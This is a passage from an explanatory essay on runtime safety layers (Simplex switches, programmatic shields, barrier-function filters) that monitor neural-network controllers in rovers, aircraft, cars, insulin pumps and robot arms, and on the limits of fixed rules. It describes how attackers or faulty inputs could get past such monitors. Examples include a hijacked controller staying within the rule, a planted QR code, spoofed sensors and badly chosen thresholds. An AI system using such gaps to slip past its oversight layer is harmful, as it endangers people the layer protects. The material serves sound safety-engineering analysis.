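The layer did not intervene in ordinary driving. The network could not request more than 1 m/s, and it completed the 20-metre course, with one left turn and one right, without triggering a stop. The thrown cardboard box did trigger one. In the simulated cyber-attack, which doubled the network's output, the rover began to weave along the straight section and drifted close to the walls. Nesti and colleagues think it did so because the network had never driven at such speeds. So the attack caused both excessive speed and unfamiliar conditions, and the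 same caps dealt with both.

The side zones are less convincing. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They judged this acceptable because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. Although the rover still got through at double speed, the settings of a safety layer should not depend on how the untrusted controller behaves.

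A few runs on a real rover can't establish a failure rate. Simulations provide far more runs. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present Aegis, a method that automatically writes small safety programs called shields. Its shield for a simulated quadcopter calculates a safe command from the aircraft's angle η and its rate of rotation ω:

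κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. For example, if η is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, κ is −0.225. A network command of −0.5 differs from κ by 0.275, so the shield lets it through. A command of +0.6 differs by 0.825, so the shield sends −0.225 instead. The rule needs two multiplications and a comparison, so it would fit easily on a small chip, although Shi and colleagues ran it as software.

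They tested shields on eight simulated machines, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Without a shield, the networks broke a safety rule in 7.9% of runs on average. With an Aegis shield they broke none, and an older method called VRL did equally well. The two methods differed in how often they intervened:

| Simulated machine | Unsafe runs per 1,000, network alone | Interventions in 1,000 runs, VRL | Interventions in 1,000 runs, Aegis |
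|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 41 | 50 | 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 211 | 120 |
| Pole on a cart, smaller network | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Pole on a cart, larger network | 96 | 826 | 690 |
| Car, 2 m from centre line allowed | 35 | 147 | 127 |
| Car, 1.5 m from centre line allowed | 60 | 292 | 139 |
| Four cars in convoy | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| Average | 79 | 473 | 313 |

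The zero violation counts are impressive, but they are test results and don't prove that the shields are safe. Shi and colleagues verified that the formula for κ is safe when it has control throughout. They chose thresholds such as 0.59 through trial runs with the particular network, looking for a value that gave no violations and few unnecessary interventions. They repeated each experiment ten times, and even 10,000 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3 in 10,000. The shields also relied on a model that matched the simulated machine almost perfectly, and a model of a real quadcopter in wind would be less accurate.

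Unlike the Simplex switch, whose guarantee holds whatever the network does, this kind of shield also needs a threshold suited to one particular network. Engineers who replaced the network would need to find a new threshold, which is awkward if the old one is in a chip.

A shield with a badly chosen threshold can be less safe than no shield. When Shi and colleagues picked thresholds at random, 11.7% of runs were unsafe, compared with 7.9% without a shield. A shield that never acted would have matched the 7.9%, so some interventions must have caused violations. The formula probably sometimes took over in states it could not recover from, or gave back control too soon. A Simplex monitor avoids this by checking that the next state is in the recoverable set.

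### Late commands, crashes and intruders

Neural networks often have irregular timing. Nesti and colleagues explain that the software and accelerator chips that run them are good at keeping the average delay short but not at limiting the longest delay, and that delays vary more when several networks share a chip. A safety layer can handle this by using a clock and sending its own command if none has arrived by the deadline.

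On the rover, a timer monitored how long the layer waited for the network's answer. In 3,000 measurements, the whole cycle, from sending the distances to receiving a command, always finished within the 100 milliseconds allowed. Passing data between the two virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of 10,000 trials. Because the rover rarely, if ever, needed protection from late commands, these results are only weak evidence that the protection works. The System-Level Simplex pendulum provides better evidence because it stayed upright when its designers deliberately caused faults in the controller software and operating system.

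A crashed computer can be harder to detect than a slow one because programs often exchange commands through shared memory, which keeps the last value written to it. If the network's computer crashes while the command is "forward at 1 m/s", that command stays in memory and may pass every later check. To prevent this, the network's computer can number each new command. If the number stops increasing, the layer treats the command as missing.

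An intruder who controls the computer running the network can keep the counter going and send any command. The layer applies the same rule to these commands as to the network's own mistakes. In the S3A experiment, the attackers sent a pendulum's motor the most harmful voltage they could, and the switch still recovered the pendulum. The simulated attack on the rover was milder.

An intruder who knows the rule can also stay within it. A hijacked rover could park across a fire exit without coming too close to anything, and a layer that checks only speed and distance would not intervene.

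### Inputs that fool the network

Someone can also attack a network through its sensors. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a printed patch or 3D-printed object can have a similar effect in the real world. Nesti and colleagues list protection against such attacks among the benefits of their design, but they left testing it to future work.

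The case for this protection therefore rests on an argument, though a fairly strong one. An intruder in full control of the network's computer could send any command that a fooled network could. A layer that withstands the intruder will also withstand the fooled network, unless the trick also affects the layer's own sensors.

That proviso matters for the rover, whose network steered by the same three lidar distances that the layer used, so an object that misled the lidar would have misled both. The rover used its camera only to detect a QR code marking the end of the course. An attacker could have taped a copy halfway along the corridor, and the rover would have stopped there and started turning on the spot. The trip would have failed without a collision, and the layer would not have prevented it.

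### Conditions outside the training data

A network may work well in the conditions it was trained on and badly in others. One way to catch this is to measure how closely the machine's behavior matches the controller's target.

In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025) trained a neural network to control a wheeled machine of five or six tonnes. Electric motors drove its hydraulic pumps, which powered the wheels. To collect training data, they gradually raised the motor commands to their maximum in a safe place under human supervision and recorded how the machine responded. The network learned which command produces a given wheel speed. The data didn't cover every kind of ground and disturbance, and collecting data that did would have been impractical.

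Both of the machine's layers compared the actual wheel speeds with the requested speeds. If the error passed a threshold, the lower layer switched from the network to an adaptive controller, which copes better with disturbances but responds less sharply. The upper layer monitored the error whichever controller was active, and shut the machine down if the disturbance became too severe to correct.

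Tests on the real machine covered the network, the adaptive controller and the combination, with the machine following a circle and an S-shaped path. They show that the handover can work on heavy equipment, but they are too few to show how often it might fail. The layers cannot detect dangers that cause no error between the requested and actual speed, such as the machine driving towards a person at exactly the requested speed.

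A badly trained network can fail even in familiar conditions. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, an early combination of Simplex with neural networks, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) deliberately undertrained a network to control an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. They tested it on a simulated patient, whose blood glucose it had to keep between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. Low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose, and no controller can remove insulin from the body. The safe controller could only turn off the pump.

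The layer therefore had to act before glucose was low. At each step it checked whether glucose would stay above 4 if the pump delivered the network's dose and then stopped. If not, it blocked the dose and turned the pump off. It took over in 250 of the first 400 runs. Phan and colleagues retrained the network after these takeovers, and the layer never had to act in the remaining 9,600 runs.

This rule covers only low glucose. If the network gave too little insulin, glucose would rise above 11, and turning off the pump would make that worse, so the layer could not protect the patient from this failure.

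### Auto GCAS and human pilots

The strongest evidence from real use involves human pilots rather than learned controllers. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, has protected pilots for more than a decade. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system combines GPS with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant.

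The laboratory lists blackouts under high g-forces, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload among the reasons pilots fly into the ground. To detect each of these, an engineer would need several different sensors and considerable knowledge of psychology. Auto GCAS responds to all of them in the same way, by pulling the aircraft away from the ground.

Before the system entered service, testers flew an F-16 for 141 hours and recorded about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. The system saved two pilots within four months, one during a steep strafing attack, the magazine reported. Including the Arizona rescue in May 2016, it has saved at least three. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation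 Week.

The potential benefit is large. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS addresses only this hazard, so preventing collisions between aircraft requires a separate system, which the laboratory has also developed.

These rescues are good evidence that a safety layer can work without identifying why the controller failed. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform with a neural network. An unconscious pilot stops giving useful commands, and a distracted one usually recovers within seconds and accepts the correction. A faulty network might steer towards the ground again each time it regained control. Auto GCAS is also less fixed than a circuit with a built-in rule, because it depends on a terrain database that someone has to keep accurate.

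### What false alarms cost

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling the aircraft up would be useless and possibly dangerous.

False alarms need to be very rare because a layer makes so many checks. Suppose it checks ten commands a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly blocks one harmless command in 100,000, it will interrupt the machine about three times per shift. If the network sends a dangerous command once in 20 shifts, staff will see more than 50 false alarms for each real one. On a machine like the rover, where someone has to acknowledge every stop, staff would soon be tempted to bypass the layer.

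Interventions can also reduce performance. In the Aegis simulations, the networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to bring the machine to a steady state. With a shield they took 23.6, and the shield's simple formula took 25.1 on its own. On this measure, adding the shield removed nearly 90% of the networks' advantage over the formula. This is surprising, since the shields intervened only 313 times in 5 million steps. Perhaps most interventions came early in a run, when the machine was furthest from steady and the network's commands were most aggressive.

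The choice of threshold helps. Aegis needed about a third fewer interventions than VRL without any extra violations, and a larger share of its interventions were necessary. A limit that changes with time can help too. Heydari Shahna (2025), in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, replaces a constant limit on error with a limit of

(A − B)e^(−kt) + B

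at time t, where A is the error allowed at the start, B is the error allowed in the long run, and k sets how quickly the limit tightens. If A is 0.5 m/s, B is 0.1 m/s and k is 1 per second, the limit is 0.5 m/s at first and about 0.15 m/s after two seconds. A heavy machine can then lag briefly when it starts moving without setting off the alarm, but it can't go on lagging. Heydari Shahna acknowledges that this kind of limit still shuts a machine down whenever the error crosses it, whether or not the situation is dangerous. The backup controller on the heavy machine is meant to make such shutdowns rarer by taking over first.

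When the network gets control back also matters. In the original Simplex design, the network stayed off until a person re-enabled it, and on the heavy machine it stayed off for the rest of the run. Phan and colleagues returned control automatically. Their simulated rover, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, had to cross a field with 12 round obstacles. At full speed, the layer took over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 metres of clear space, and the network could resume once there were 0.81 metres. The layer took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the safe controller then drove for about 16 seconds on average, longer than the 14 or 15 seconds a whole trip typically took.

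Retraining the network reduced the number of takeovers without any change to the layer, so it is well suited to a layer in fixed hardware. While the safe controller drove, the rover's network kept proposing commands that were not carried out, and a training program penalised those the layer would have blocked. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the layer from 1,000 starting points, ending a run at the first command the layer would have blocked. Before retraining, 100 runs ended this way and 865 reached the target. After retraining, 8 ended this way and 970 reached the target. The test counted commands the layer would have blocked, not collisions, and some of those commands might have been harmless.

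How safely a network behaves without its filter depends greatly on how training treats blocked commands. In a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks behind a filter that replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and used the safe command as the training example. When they tested these networks without the filter, all 1,000 runs ended in a dangerous command, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their own dangerous commands completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The filter had kept the pendulum safe without correcting the first group of networks, much as the Therac-20's fuses kept that machine safe without removing its underlying fault.

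## Can fixed logic see the hazards it must stop?

A safety layer can block a dangerous command only if its readings show that the command is dangerous. This was rarely a problem for Nucleus, because every fact it needed, such as a segment's range or a message's route, was a number stored in the computer. Someone might have entered the wrong number, but Nucleus never had to estimate one. Even memory faults could often be detected. GEC Computers lists parity errors, in which a check bit no longer matches the data, among the problems Nucleus reported.

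A safety layer has to measure the distance to a wall, which has no check bit to reveal an error, and then predict how far the vehicle will travel before it stops. The measurement or the prediction can be wrong even if the layer's logic is flawless and unwritable.

### Broken, blocked and deceived sensors

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that a control barrier function requires exact knowledge of the machine's state. Real machines often have only noisy estimates, and small errors can be enough to cause a collision. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s with 1.5 m of clear floor could safely accelerate for one more control period. Suppose the speed sensor reads 2 m/s but the true speed is 2.2 m/s. After that period, the vehicle is moving at 2.3 m/s with 1.275 m left, but it needs 1.32 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about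 0.4 m/s even with full braking.

If engineers know the largest possible error, the layer can always assume an error that large. Nanayakkara and colleagues also describe a correction to the filter that engineers can design without knowing the size of the error. Random noise is harder to rule out. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that any run of readings has a small chance of being wildly wrong. Taking more readings reduces the risk, but reducing it to one failure in a billion hours could take longer than a moving vehicle can wait.

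A monitor can also fail because its information is out of date, one of several causes listed in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026). If a distance sensor freezes for half a second while the vehicle approaches a wall at 2 m/s, its reading ends up a metre too long.

Fog, smoke and dust block a lidar's laser beams. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The lidar in the paper's simulations had a range of 100 m in clear air, which would fall to 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. It sat 2.3 m above the ground, so in dense fog its beams would not reach the road. If the layer treats a missing reflection as empty space, it will let the car drive on.

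An attacker, unlike noise, can choose the most harmful error. Suppose a robot has two distance sensors, and an attacker may control either one. If one reads 1 m and the other 3 m, no calculation can show which is right. With three sensors and only one corrupted, the other two agree. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this for mobile phone networks run by learned controllers. To withstand q corrupted channels, the monitor must be able to work out whether the system is safe after losing any 2q channels.

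The requirement is weaker if engineers know which sensors an attacker can't reach. If those sensors are enough to establish whether the system is safe, safety can still be checked even when all the others are corrupted at once. This is a good reason to wire a few simple sensors directly to a robot's safety layer instead of passing their readings through the computer that runs the neural network.

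Encryption and digital signatures don't solve the problem, because they can show which device sent a reading, but Al-Eryani's attacker can create real interference and let the phones report it accurately. Likewise, anyone can stop a delivery robot by holding a board in front of it, since the lidar reading is correct and the safety layer should brake.

### A detector with a proven limit

A working sensor may still fail to register a hazard. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, all with published investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion at the roadside. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

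A car doesn't need to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. Perception Simplex therefore keeps the neural network for driving and adds a simpler detector that reports only whether something is there. The detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, uses a lidar with many beams stacked vertically. It calculates the slope between each point and the one above it. The slope is close to zero on a flat road but rises sharply where the beams hit the back of a car. A change of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle.

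*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) was the first to derive the rule's limits mathematically, which is possible because the rule is geometric. Lidar beams spread out with distance. Two beams one degree apart are about 17 cm apart at 10 m and 35 cm apart at 20 m, so a more distant object must be taller to guarantee that enough beams hit it. The detector always finds an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

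This bound gives a safe speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a is the car's braking deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For an obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of a saloon car's rear end, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. These figures imply that D is about 21 m. The lidar could measure distances up to 100 m, but beyond D its beams were too far apart to guarantee detecting an obstacle that low. The assumed delay looks short. Their worst measured times for the detector and the fault check add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

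While the car drives, the layer compares its own list of obstacles with the network's. If the network has missed one that the car could hit before stopping, the layer applies the brakes and the trip ends. In simulations, Bansal and colleagues hid a stationary vehicle from the network at starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. The outcomes were the same as with immediate braking when the car was below the safe speed, but it crashed more often than with immediate braking when it was above that speed.

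Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. Sixteen clear-weather scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the bound to apply and also posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched all but 163 of these. The researchers inspected those 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the human label was misplaced or larger than the object, and in the other ten the detector had split a vehicle in two. The result is encouraging, but it covers only clear weather and depends partly on the researchers' judgement of the 163 unmatched objects.

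Several ordinary hazards lie outside the guarantee:

- **Glass, mirrors and very dark surfaces** may return too little light.
- **Thin objects** can fit between neighbouring columns of beams. At 21 m, the lidar in the simulations could miss anything narrower than about 37 cm.
- **Nearby objects** can sit below the lowest beam. Waymo's main lidar first meets the ground 6.7 m away, so the car needs other sensors for anything closer.
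- **Gentle slopes** of less than 10 degrees count as ground.
- **Objects moving towards the car** can reach it before it has stopped. The proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that group points and remove false detections. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the bound to air taxis, but it still applies only to obstacles too large to fit between the beams, which probably excludes many overhead cables.

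Perception Simplex handles obstacles the network misses, but not bad decisions about obstacles it detects. If the network misses a deer, the layer brakes, but it releases the brakes once the network detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that swerving or stopping might cause a worse crash, and that the layer can't determine when it would. But the same rule would let the car drive into a parked truck that the network had detected. Preventing that requires a separate check on the network's commands, such as a Simplex switch.

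### Letting the layer use learned perception

The fixed detector cannot distinguish a car parked in the next lane from one blocking the road, so it often brakes for both. A neural network distinguishes them much better, but if the safety layer relies on the network's output, the network becomes part of the safety mechanism, as Anderson's rule about exempt programs implies.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the safety layer still finds obstacles with the fixed detector but takes the lane boundaries from the network. The layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further to the side.

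To decide which learned outputs the layer may use, they draw a diagram of the car's software with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can spread to another. An output is acceptable if no chain of arrows connects its source, in either direction, with the network's obstacle detector. They rule out anything upstream of the detector, such as the step that prepares the camera images, because a fault there could both hide a truck from the network and mislead the layer. They also rule out downstream functions, which would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

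The argument for using lane detection has two cases. If the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the layer has correct lane data, so it brakes for the missed obstacle. If lane detection fails, the car may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the layer does about obstacles. Bansal and colleagues compare this to brake failure, which no Simplex design covers. They conclude that the new design has the same guarantee as Perception Simplex.

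That conclusion depends on how one states the old guarantee. The 2022 theorem had no condition about lanes. Below the safe speed, it covered any sufficiently large stationary obstacle that the network missed, even if the network also misplaced the lane boundaries. With the new design, a misplaced boundary could make a stopped truck appear to be in the next lane, and the layer would release the throttle instead of braking.

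The 2026 paper acknowledges the extra risk when both functions fail. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident 50% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the layer 50% of the time. If both functions fail, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of an accident with Perception Simplex, 70% with Synergistic Simplex and 90% with the network alone. Synergistic Simplex is therefore a reasonable trade if double failures are rare.

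Simultaneous faults in obstacle and lane detection may not be rare if the two functions share sensors or a network. In the tests, both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single network that combines camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues class the two functions as independent because obstacle detection does not use the lane output. But the outputs of such a network usually share most of its early layers, so glare on the camera, or an unfamiliar scene that confuses those layers, could corrupt both. The fault would then reach the safety layer through the lane output, and the ban on upstream functions is meant to close much the same route.

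The experiments could not reveal this problem. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the sensors worked and the lanes were correct, then created the fault by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. Each design had ten simulated runs with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten with an obstacle beside it:

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
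|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The gain in completed routes is large, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. The main benefit was avoiding unnecessary stops, since both protected designs were about equally slow when they finished a route.

The layer can also tell the network about an obstacle the network has missed and let it plan again before braking. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because it sometimes changed lanes early enough. This half of the proposal is much easier to accept because the layer does not have to rely on the network. It checks the new plan with its own detector and brakes if the plan is unsafe.

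### The slippery floor

Perfect sensors would not protect a vehicle whose safety layer has the wrong figure for its brakes. Take the braking example again, with accurate readings, but put the vehicle on a wet floor where it can slow by only 1 m/s² instead of 2:

1. The vehicle is moving at 2 m/s with 1.5 m of clear floor, and the network asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s². The layer calculates that 1.3075 m is enough and approves the command.
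2. After 0.1 seconds the vehicle has travelled 0.205 m and is doing 2.1 m/s. The layer blocks the next command and brakes.
3. On this floor the vehicle needs 2.1²/(2 × 1) = 2.205 m to stop. The command was therefore safe only with 0.205 + 2.205 = 2.41 m of clear floor.
4. With only 1.295 m left, the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.35 m/s.

Refusing the first command would not have prevented the collision. At 2 m/s the vehicle needed 2 m to stop, so it would still have hit the wall at 1 m/s. It had left the true recoverable set half a metre earlier, when every check was still passing.

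Koopman and colleagues list other causes of longer stops besides water: worn, wet or overheated brakes, poor tyres, slopes and bends. On a ramp that drops 1 m in every 12, gravity reduces the vehicle's deceleration by about 0.8 m/s², so stopping from 2.1 m/s takes about 1.86 m instead of 1.10 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the vehicle, which leaves less for braking. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) examines roads that are slippery on one side only. Full braking there would make the car spin, so the controller has to brake less on the side with better grip, which lengthens the stop.

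The formula itself can also be incomplete. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Intel and Mobileye used in their test fleet, includes a formula for the minimum distance to the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues found that it compared only where the two cars would stop, and they corrected it. Suppose the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², while the rear car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, they need 10 m and 11.25 m to stop, so the original formula requires a gap of 1.25 m. But after one second the rear car has travelled 10 m and the front car only 7.5 m. They need a gap of at least 2.5 m, and with 1.25 m they collide before either has stopped.

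A filter can tolerate some error in its model. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests of a partly learned filter on 16 obstacle layouts, with less friction than its training data assumed. With friction at 85% of the assumed value, the planner was unsafe on three layouts without the filter and on none with it. At 70%, it was unsafe on seven without the filter and on one with it. The wet floor in the example halves the braking, a larger error than either.

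### What engineers can do, and what it costs

The usual way to handle a model that may be wrong is to add a safety margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the safety predicted for the next step, and passes a command only if enough remains. Hobbs and colleagues describe another method, which predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of one. On the vehicle, either method could amount to always assuming that the floor is wet. The vehicle would then need 2.41 m of clear floor to accelerate, even when the floor is dry and 1.31 m is enough.

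Safety margins become impractical when they have to cover every possible condition. A car guaranteed never to hit the one in front would have to allow for the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world, according to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020). Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a car that always kept the distance suitable for an icy hill. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as dry and flat or wet and steep, and proving a separate rule for each, so that the car could drive normally in good conditions. But something has to choose the category, and if it chooses "dry" on a wet road, the layer will apply a rule proven only for dry roads.

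The vehicle often has to slow down less than expected to allow for weaker braking, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With 1.5 m of clear floor, it could pass the check at up to about 2.16 m/s on the dry floor and 1.53 m/s on the wet one, so halving the assumed braking reduces its speed by less than a third. A lower speed also allows for shorter sensor range and late readings. But if the layer can't detect when the floor is dry, the vehicle must keep to the lower speed there too.

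Engineers can compensate for blocked or faulty sensors by adding sensors that work differently. Radar can detect objects through fog too thick for a lidar, and a bumper switch can detect glass, though only on contact. Extra sensors cost money and need their own analysis, and they help less when the same event disables them all. Mud can cover both a lidar and a camera, and one power fault can turn both off. Because of these shared failures, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

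When two sensors disagree, the layer can assume the more dangerous reading is correct or stop the machine. This protects against a fault in either sensor but makes false alarms more common. If each sensor gives a false reading once in 1,000 hours, the machine will stop unnecessarily about twice in that time, compared with once if it had a single sensor. An attacker can also stop the machine by corrupting just one sensor.

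Stopping can be harmful. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a robot in a hospital corridor as stretchers approach at 3 m/s and fill its usable width. The robot's top speed is 2.85 m/s, so it can't outrun them, and if it stops it blocks their way. It has to move into a side room without hitting any of the 50 people walking around. A layer that can only brake would leave it in the corridor.

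## Which harms cannot be written as a fixed rule?

Even if every sensor is perfect, the figure for the brakes is right and nobody can alter the logic, the layer can use only its readings, the network's command and whatever it has stored from earlier. If a harmless case and a harmful one give the same values for all three, a fixed rule must allow both or block both.

### A sponge and a knife

Suppose a robot arm in a care home has a fixed safety layer that reads the joint angles, speeds and motor forces, and keeps the hand below 0.25 m/s and its push below 10 newtons. The network commands a slow stroke along a resident's forearm. This washes the resident if the hand holds a wet sponge, but causes a serious injury if it holds a kitchen knife of the same weight. Ten newtons spread over 50 square centimetres of sponge produces a pressure of 2 kilopascals. The same force on a knife edge 5 centimetres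 long and a hundredth of a millimetre thick produces 20 megapascals, ten thousand times as much. The layer's readings are the same in both cases, at least until the blade is already cutting.

A fixed rule gives one decision, D(z), for each z, where z is all the information available to the layer. If z is the same for washing with the sponge and cutting with the knife, the decision is the same too. Making the rule longer doesn't change this. Blocking at random would block washes and cuts at the same rate, and slowing the command down would slow both.

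The designer therefore has to choose between refusing harmless washes and allowing cuts. Let p be the share of such strokes that involve a knife, H the harm of a cut and W the harm of a refused wash. Blocking every stroke is better only if pH is greater than (1 − p)W. If one stroke in 100,000 involves a knife, and a cut is 10,000 times as bad as a refused wash, then pH is only a tenth of W, so the best fixed rule allows every stroke, including those with a knife.

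If each tool carried an identifying chip, the safety layer could forbid a robot arm from touching a person while it held a knife. But the chip would give the same reading whether the arm was handing the knife to a cook or to a toddler.

A camera produces different images of a sponge and a knife, and of a cook and a toddler, so the argument about identical inputs does not apply to it. However, nobody knows how to write out by hand the steps that turn millions of pixel values into "knife, near a small child". Trained networks can do this fairly well, but using one makes a neural network part of the safety mechanism.

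Both obstacles are easy to overlook because engineers use "safety" in a broad sense and a narrow one. Hobbs and colleagues define it broadly for critical systems, as freedom from conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss, such as injury, pollution or mission failure. Their filters enforce safety in the narrow sense, as a set of inequalities φ(x) ≥ 0 on the machine's state x. Someone has to translate the losses into these inequalities, which is impossible for a loss that depends on something outside x.

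### Harm that adds up

A fixed rule misses some harms only because it doesn't track past actions, like the overdose from a pump that capped each dose separately. Limiting the running total of doses fixes this. A pump limited to 2 units an hour can still deliver 48 in a day, so if the patient can tolerate only 30 a day, the layer also needs a daily limit.

A daily limit can still fail if its counter resets at a fixed time. Suppose the layer allows 30 units per calendar day and resets its counter at midnight. A pump that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and delivers 2 units an hour reaches 30 units at midnight. The counter then resets, and the pump delivers another 30 units by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. Every 24-hour stretch in that period contains 48 units, the same as with no daily limit. Limiting the total over the *last* 24 hours prevents this and requires storing only about two dozen numbers, which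 must survive a restart.

Even a correct total covers only what passes through the layer. If a nurse also gives the drug as tablets, or a second pump has its own limit of 30, the patient can receive far too much while every pump stays within its limit. Engineers also have to decide in advance which quantities to count. A cleaning robot could obey every limit on speed and force and still leave a little water on the same stair each evening, and the layer would not detect this because nobody would have installed a counter for it.

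### When doing nothing is the harm

A pump that delivers nothing satisfies both the hourly and the daily limit, and a patient who depends on the drug may die. A minimum of, say, half a unit an hour, which the layer would deliver itself if the network didn't, could prevent that, but it would harm a patient who is reacting badly to the drug and needs none. A rule with both a minimum and a maximum works only if some reading shows whether to give the drug or withhold it. A pacemaker's backup has a comparable reading, because a missing heartbeat calls for one particular action. The artificial pancreas had a reading too, but its safe controller could only turn the pump off.

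The proof behind the Simplex switch assumes that every recoverable state has a safe action. If every available command in a state leads to some harm, that state isn't recoverable, and if all the machine's states are like this, the recoverable set is empty. The proof is then still valid but provides no protection.

More often, a safe state exists in most places but not all. A vehicle stopped on a railway crossing is in great danger even if it has kept its distance from every obstacle. Engineers can add a rule for this, such as "do not enter a crossing unless there is room on the far side", and store the positions of the crossings. They can do the same for fire exits, tram lines and the live lanes of a motorway. Each exception is easy enough to write once someone has thought of it, but there is no clear point at which the list is complete.

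Sometimes every option risks harming someone. If a child runs out in front of a van and a motorcyclist is following closely, full braking protects the child but endangers the motorcyclist. A safety layer can apply a ranking of harms, but someone has to choose the ranking beforehand, without knowing how fast the motorcyclist will react.

Failures to help are even harder to write as a fixed rule. A care-home robot that rolls past a resident lying on the floor has broken no limit on its motion. A rule could make it call a nurse whenever someone lies on the floor for more than two minutes, but it would then also call one when residents lie down during an exercise class. Falls are also only one of the countless situations in which a decent helper would act, and a fixed rule can cover only those that its designers listed.

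### Robots that take instructions

These problems were less pressing when each robot did one job. A welding robot always holds the same torch, so its designers can work out in advance what every permitted motion will do. Newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A user may ask the same arm to wipe a table, pour a drink or tidy a child's bedroom.

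Developers of these robots generally separate judgements about meaning from limits on motion. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on one family of models, describes "semantic" safety reasoning and lower-level systems such as collision avoidance as separate layers. It calls the commonsense constraints of working around people "innumerable". Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds operational safeguards and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each an imperfect barrier.

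In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the sponge-and-knife argument experimentally. They built pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in what the movement means. In one pair, the robot hands a baby either a toy or a knife. In another, it puts either rubbish or a valuable object in the bin. They trained the models only on the harmless versions, then tested them on both.

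On a real Franka Panda arm, with a soft mannequin for the baby and a person at the emergency stop, a model called π₀ completed the following share of its trials:

| Task | Harmless version | Harmful version | Harmless version, after refusal training | Harmful version, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
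| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
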